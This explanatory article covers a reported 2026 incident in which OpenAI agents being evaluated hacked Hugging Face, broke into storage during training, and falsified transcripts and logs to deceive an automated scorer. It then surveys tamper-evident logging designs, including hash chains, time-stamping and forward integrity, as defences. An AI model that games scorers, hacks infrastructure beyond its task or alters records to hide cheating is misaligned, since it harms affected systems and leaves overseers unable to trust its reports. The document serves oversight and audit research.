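Critics have mostly objected to what OpenAI left out. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) complains that OpenAI's technical report mostly failed to answer the open questions and contained little self-reflection about the company's decisions and safety culture. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the report omits the prompt the agents received. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation and limited it to the week of the attack. That limit matters for the question of altered records. METR found no successful retroactive alteration up to 13 July, but agents gained much greater access to OpenAI's systems over the next six days, and METR says it can't rule out a success in that period.

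METR is more positive about OpenAI's cooperation. It received transcripts with the agents' reasoning unredacted, and when it pointed out gaps in the first set, OpenAI invited it back twice to work with more data. METR acknowledges that its wish to encourage other companies to allow such investigations influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

### Why the agents did it

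Most of what METR found is explained by agents trying to get a passing score. In the cases METR saw, every agent that gave a reason for manipulating its transcript said it was trying to trick the automated scorer. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents put nearly all their effort into convincing the scorer that they had obtained the flag legitimately.

The attack on Hugging Face had a similar purpose. METR had its analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for around 60%, and finding solutions or transcripts for around 30%. METR did not check these classifications in detail. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more, but in both accounts the agents wanted a better score.

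The agents did not disguise their reasoning, even though it was part of the transcript. This could mean that they did not mind who read it. But one of them wondered whether its thoughts were logged at all, so they may have assumed that the scorer would not see their reasoning. Their openness is therefore weak evidence about what they would have done if they had expected someone to read everything.

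The agents could have been pursuing a score and also intending to conceal, because the false entries were meant to hide cheating from a scorer. It is less clear whether the agents also wanted to deceive people. METR's searches found only rare and weak signs of this, mostly directed at Hugging Face, such as the misleading description of malicious code. But the searches also found only three to six agents that considered telling a human about the hacking and cheating, and none of them did. METR's analysts were credulous and could have missed signs of deception. The agent's intended audience makes limited difference to an overseer, since a transcript falsified to fool a scorer will also mislead a person who trusts it.

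Intent can be even harder to establish from outside. In October 2026 the security firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI agents had collected data from 55 websites of governments and other institutions and erased some records of their activity. The firm could not determine whether the cover-up was deliberate, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*. It also could not rule out that constraints imposed during a test had produced the behaviour, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*.

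The design of the test contributed to the July incident. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI was also running the models with reduced safeguards, and the agents that drove the incident used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning. In a later evaluation, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when it ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI gives no corresponding figure for tampering with transcripts.

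Training had already rewarded similar behaviour, so the test cannot be the whole explanation. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating increased over the training runs that led to the incident. The company's agents also cheated on tests unrelated to hacking, including one with a spreadsheet. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities and motivations of AI agents, told The Business Times that cheating on different kinds of test is more worrying than cheating on one kind.

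The agents' incentive to falsify their transcripts came entirely from a mistaken belief about the scoring. OpenAI had not made the score depend on the transcript, but the agents had read that ExploitGym did. Leaving transcripts out of the score therefore doesn't remove the incentive if agents believe that transcripts count. To test whether the pursuit of score explains the tampering, an evaluator could give agents the same impossible tasks and convince half of them that only the flag counts. If that half did not try to alter their transcripts, the pursuit of score would be enough to explain the tampering. METR could not have run this experiment on the model behind most of the incident, because OpenAI had already deactivated it.

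## Append-only and tamper-evident records

In the July 2026 tests, agents edited the log files they could reach, but the transcripts stayed the same because a separate system had recorded them. The tank's manager could likewise keep the log where the robot can't change it. The structure of a POMDP already prevents the robot from changing the spill at time 1. It doesn't by itself prevent the robot from changing the time 2 log entry at time 3, so someone has to build the log to prevent that.

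### Prevention, detection and agreement

Write Lₜ[j] for the j-th entry in the log at time t. A log is append-only if, for every existing entry j and every action aₜ,

Lₜ₊₁[j] = Lₜ[j]

This is a condition on the transition function. If it holds, the argument about past states also applies to log entries, because what an entry contains when it is read depends only on what happened up to the moment it was written. The robot can still add a line such as "Monday's entry was a false alarm", which may change the manager's conclusion, but the manager sees both lines.

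Software can't guarantee this condition by itself. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that no cryptographic method can prevent someone from deleting log entries. Prevention takes hardware that can write but not erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. (If the robot has arms, the printout also needs a locked room.)

Detecting changes to a log is easier than preventing them, because a short check value is much easier to protect than a whole log. The robot may be able to change the log, but the manager has a check value computed from the original entries and stored where the robot can't change it. In the model, this adds a part to the state that the robot's actions can't affect. If the robot changes any old entries, the log will no longer match that part.

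The manager can also keep several records with different writers. If no single action can change all of them, altering one makes it disagree with the others. A separate record can also expose honest errors, which a check value can't. Suppose a second sensor, also right with probability 0.9 and with independent errors, writes to its own log. When both logs contain "no spill", the probability of a spill is about 0.005, compared with 0.045 for one log.

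### A hash chain with three entries

Most detection methods use a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) requires that the function be easy to compute and that nobody be able to find two different texts with the same hash in any practical amount of time.

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. The hashes in this table are made up and shortened. Real ones often have 64 characters.

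| Entry | Text | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this whole entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday: spill | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Tuesday: no spill | 7c1e | d25a |
| 3 | Wednesday: no spill | d25a | 3e88 |

Suppose someone changes Monday's entry to "no spill":

1. Monday's entry now has a different hash, say 40b9. Tuesday's entry still contains 7c1e, so the two no longer match.
2. Putting 40b9 into Tuesday's entry repairs that mismatch but changes Tuesday's entry, so its own hash becomes, say, 91f3. Wednesday's entry still contains d25a.
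3. Putting 91f3 into Wednesday's entry repairs that one too, but the hash of Wednesday's entry is now c60d instead of 3e88.

The altered file is now consistent, so nothing in it reveals the change. The manager can detect the change only with a copy of the value 3e88 kept somewhere else. That one value is enough to check all three entries, or a year of entries, because each hash depends on everything before it.

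Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested this on a logging system for AI agents. They edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten changes but missed the one to the final entry, because no later entry contained its hash. They also recorded a second, internally consistent version of the log. The chain alone never detected this, but comparison with hashes published elsewhere always did.

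### Showing when a record existed

The manager can rely on their own copy of the hash, but an outsider would have to trust the manager about when it was made. Haber and Stornetta wanted evidence of a record's date that required less trust. They modeled their approach on a laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages that a notary stamps regularly.

The simplest digital version is to deposit a copy of each document with a time-stamping service. But the service can then read the document, has to store it and may lose it. Haber and Stornetta improve on this by sending only the document's hash. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it, and doesn't need to store anything.

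A dishonest service could still sign a false date. To prevent this, each certificate includes data from the one before. The service can't postdate a document, because the certificate would need to include data from requests the service hasn't received yet. It can't backdate a document either, because other clients already hold the certificates that should have followed, and a sceptic can ask to see them. The only remaining fraud is to invent a chain of certificates longer than the sceptic is willing to check.

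Haber and Stornetta's other scheme needs no central service. The document's hash determines a random panel of k users, who must all sign the date. If half of all users are dishonest and k is 40, a forger would have to try about a trillion (2⁴⁰) hashes to get an entirely dishonest panel.

According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995. The post includes 2018 photographs of Haber with the chain's then-current hash printed in the New York Times. Anyone who wanted to replace that hash would have to replace the newspaper in every library that keeps it.

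A time-stamp shows that a record existed by a certain time, not that the record is true or that its author wrote it at that time. Time-stamping is most useful when done routinely. Haber and Stornetta describe a company that stamps all its documents daily, so that by the time anyone knows which ones are incriminating, it is too late to alter them. The same routine would help with the tank's monthly bonus. If the manager has the log's hash stamped each morning, a robot that gains access on the last day cannot change the earlier entries without leaving evidence.

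If someone breaks the hash function, every time-stamp that relied on it comes into doubt. Stamping the old certificates again with a newer function before the old one is broken avoids this.

### Entries made before a takeover

Some machines have to keep their own logs because they are only occasionally in contact with a computer that anyone trusts. Schneier and Kelsey's method gives such a machine forward integrity, meaning that entries made before an attacker takes over stay protected afterwards. It works as follows:

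1. The machine and a trusted computer share a secret key, A₀.
2. When the machine writes entry j, it extends the hash chain and uses the current key, Aⱼ, to compute an authentication code. Nobody can compute a valid code without the key.
3. The machine computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and permanently deletes Aⱼ.

The hash function H works in only one direction, so an attacker who takes over the machine finds the next key but can't work back to the earlier ones. The attacker therefore can't produce valid codes for altered versions of old entries. The trusted computer still has A₀, so it can calculate every key and check every code.

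In the tank example, the sensor writes its entry at time 2, and the logging machine deletes the key for that entry before the robot acts at time 3. Even a robot with full control of the machine from time 3 onwards can't alter the entry undetected. It can delete the entry, but the trusted computer will detect the gap when the two machines next communicate.

Schneier and Kelsey state that no method protects entries written after the takeover, because the machine then writes whatever the attacker wants. An attacker who arrives before the machine has deleted the latest key can also falsify the latest entry. Schneier and Kelsey let the designer choose how often the machine reports, and they advise more frequent reports where takeovers are more likely. If the machine had a fast, reliable and permanent connection, it could send each entry away as soon as it was written, and the method would be unnecessary.

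### Logs that outsiders check

Forward integrity depends on the assumption that the machine can be trusted until it is compromised. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the log keeper may be dishonest from the start. After each event, the keeper has to publish a signed hash of the whole log so far. Auditors can then demand proof that a particular event is still in the log and that the current log extends an earlier version without changing it. They also need to compare the hashes that different people received, since the keeper could otherwise show each of them a different history.

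Crosby and Wallach stress that a log is tamper-evident only if someone audits it frequently, so the amount of data each audit requires matters. With a plain hash chain, proving that one event is in a log of 80 million could take 800 megabytes. They arrange the hashes in a tree instead. The log keeper hashes each event, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. To check one event, an auditor needs only one neighbouring hash at each level, and a tree for 80 million events has 27 levels. In their prototype, the proof takes 3 kilobytes.

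*Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) adapts the tree to smart devices with unreliable connections. Each device sends the hash and time of every entry to a trusted "log notary", such as its manufacturer or a regulator. The notary keeps about 8 kilobytes per device per hour, or roughly 70 megabytes a year, however many entries there are. This is enough to locate an alteration to within a second. Another device that took part in a recorded event can also get a receipt. If someone later wipes a smart lock's log, for example, the device that opened the lock can still prove that the lock recorded the opening.

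### What protection does not provide

A protected log preserves false entries as well as true ones. After a spill, the tank's sensor writes "no spill" one time in ten, and a hash chain keeps that error. Perfect protection therefore lowers the probability that a spill occurred, given a "no spill" entry, only to 0.045. Protection also doesn't help if the robot mops up the puddle before the sensor takes its reading.

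An event that nobody records leaves no broken link in the chain. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a log's integrity from its completeness. An auditor can test completeness only against a record that the agent doesn't write. In the paper's made-up example, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent keeps a log, a separate server records approvals, and the mail gateway records deliveries.

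For one email, all three records show the same recipient and attachment. For another, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm, and the gateway delivered the email, but the server has no record of the approval. If the server's log is complete, the firm's claim is false. For a third email, the server's log for that hour is missing, so nobody can tell whether a user approved it. A hash chain on the agent's own log would not have settled either of the last two cases. An email that bypassed both the gateway and the agent's log might not appear in any of the three records.

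Detecting a change also doesn't restore what was there before. Agent Flight Recorder publishes only a 32-byte hash for each batch of events, so if every copy of the log is gone, the hash proves that a log existed but not what it contained. For the tank, what the manager can infer from a detected change depends on what the manager knows about the robot. If the robot alters only "spill" entries, without checking whether they are true, an altered entry must originally have been "spill", and the probability of a spill is 0.79. If the robot is equally likely to alter either kind of entry, the probability stays at 0.3. With a copy of the original entry, the manager wouldn't have to guess what it was.

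### How likely detection has to be

Prevention takes the option of altering the log away from the robot, while detection only makes it risky. After a "spill" entry, the robot earns 0 for that night if it leaves the entry alone. If it overwrites the entry, it gains 1 when nobody notices and loses L when the manager detects the change, which happens with probability d. Its expected gain is

(1 − d) − dL = 1 − d(1 + L)

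Overwriting therefore pays only if d is below 1/(1 + L). If L is 4, the threshold is 0.2.

The expected penalty for each overwrite, called w earlier, is therefore w = d(1 + L). Even when detection is too rare to stop the robot from overwriting, it can make honest work more attractive. A robot that overwrites freely tightens the valve only if the effort v is below 0.24w. With L = 4 and d = 0.1, w is 0.5, so the limit on v is 0.12. With L still at 4, once d passes 0.2, the robot stops overwriting and the limit rises to 0.24, the same as for a robot with no access to the log.

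A fixed penalty deters tampering much less when the bonus is monthly. An unaltered log has about ten "spill" entries in 30 nights. Comparing one saved hash with the log exposes ten changes as easily as one, so d is the probability that the manager makes the comparison. Overwriting all ten entries gains 10 if nobody notices, so it is worthwhile on average whenever d is below 10/(10 + L). With L = 4, this threshold is 0.71. To bring it back down to 0.2, the manager would have to raise L to 40.

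The calculation depends on the robot's belief about d, which can be wrong. The July agents, for example, worried about a check that OpenAI was not running. The robot must also have something to lose. If an agent expects to fail whatever it does, L is close to 0 and the threshold is close to 1, so only near-certain detection would remove the incentive. For such agents, keeping the log out of reach is a better safeguard than penalties.

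### How well AI agents' logs are protected

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examined open-source agents that people run on their own computers. Most kept a simple log file without the safeguards that operating systems give their own logs. The researchers tested four popular agents and managed to tamper with the log files of three. They mostly used default settings and left out more tightly managed coding assistants, so the result doesn't show how well AI companies protect their internal logs.

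*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades the protection of records as none, append-only, hash-chained or signed. Only two of the approaches it surveys offer any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. The paper argues that this protection comes first in an audit, because a record that seems to contain everything an auditor needs may have been silently changed. In its tests, checking each action before it ran and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

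*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends keeping the audit log in a separate store that the agent can't modify. The software around the model should write the entries, since the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The paper also cites a study that found few approvals and no timestamps in existing agent logs, and protecting such logs wouldn't supply the missing information.

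*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) presents a more ambitious design, which responds to recent cases of agents escaping their test environments. It runs the agent in one virtual machine and handles all the agent's network and file access from a second, which the hardware isolates from the first. The second machine also writes the log and sends it to a remote append-only ledger. Each new secure web connection must wait until the ledger has recorded it, but file operations go ahead immediately.

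If an agent also took over the second machine, it couldn't change what the ledger already held. It could falsify records from the last few seconds that had not yet reached the ledger, and nobody could trust any record made after the takeover. Schneier and Kelsey's method can't protect records made after a takeover either, but it leaves fewer earlier records exposed, because each entry is protected as soon as the machine deletes its key. Airlock increased average task time from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%, but this figure leaves out the ledger and comes from a prototype that imitates the necessary hardware, because no commercial processor had it yet.

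A tamper-evident log takes few computing resources. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage per event, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. They estimate that publishing a hash on a low-cost blockchain network after every 100 events would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events. Most of their measurements used simulated workloads, but even several times these amounts would be small compared with what it takes to run a model.

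Privacy is a harder problem because a permanent log can contain users' messages and files that people may want to delete. Bindschaedler and colleagues put only hashes and basic details in the permanent log and encrypt the full content elsewhere, with a separate key for each event. An auditor investigating three events gets three keys. Destroying the keys makes the content unreadable, although they don't claim this always satisfies European data protection law.

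Hashes can also leak information. If a tank entry can only be "spill" or "no spill", anyone can hash both phrases and see which one matches. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for identifiers, which outsiders can't test this way.

Researchers disagree about whether a log should include the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to capture it, including plans the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and because providers may forbid customers to log it. Leaving it out would hinder an investigation like METR's, which relied on the agents' reasoning to find out why they had falsified their transcripts.

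Outside auditors also need access to the log itself, since a published hash is of little use without it. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, a hash chain and write-once storage are enough for a company's internal audits, and a time-stamping service may suit two companies that agree on whom to trust. They consider a public blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties have no such agreement.

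The law so far requires less than these designs provide. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, but it doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection. Zhao and colleagues report that it will apply to some systems from December 2027 and to others from August 2028. They also quote a draft internet standard that requires agents' audit records to be tamper-evident, but the draft isn't legally binding.

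The Singapore Consensus makes deployers, the organisations that put agents to use, responsible for configuring tamper-evidence and protecting the logs. Deployers are in the best position to do this, but they may also want to hide an agent's mistakes. Shah and Kathrotia's design explicitly doesn't cover an operator who can rewrite the store. A log that only the deployer holds and checks can therefore be good evidence against the agent but weak evidence in a dispute with the deployer.
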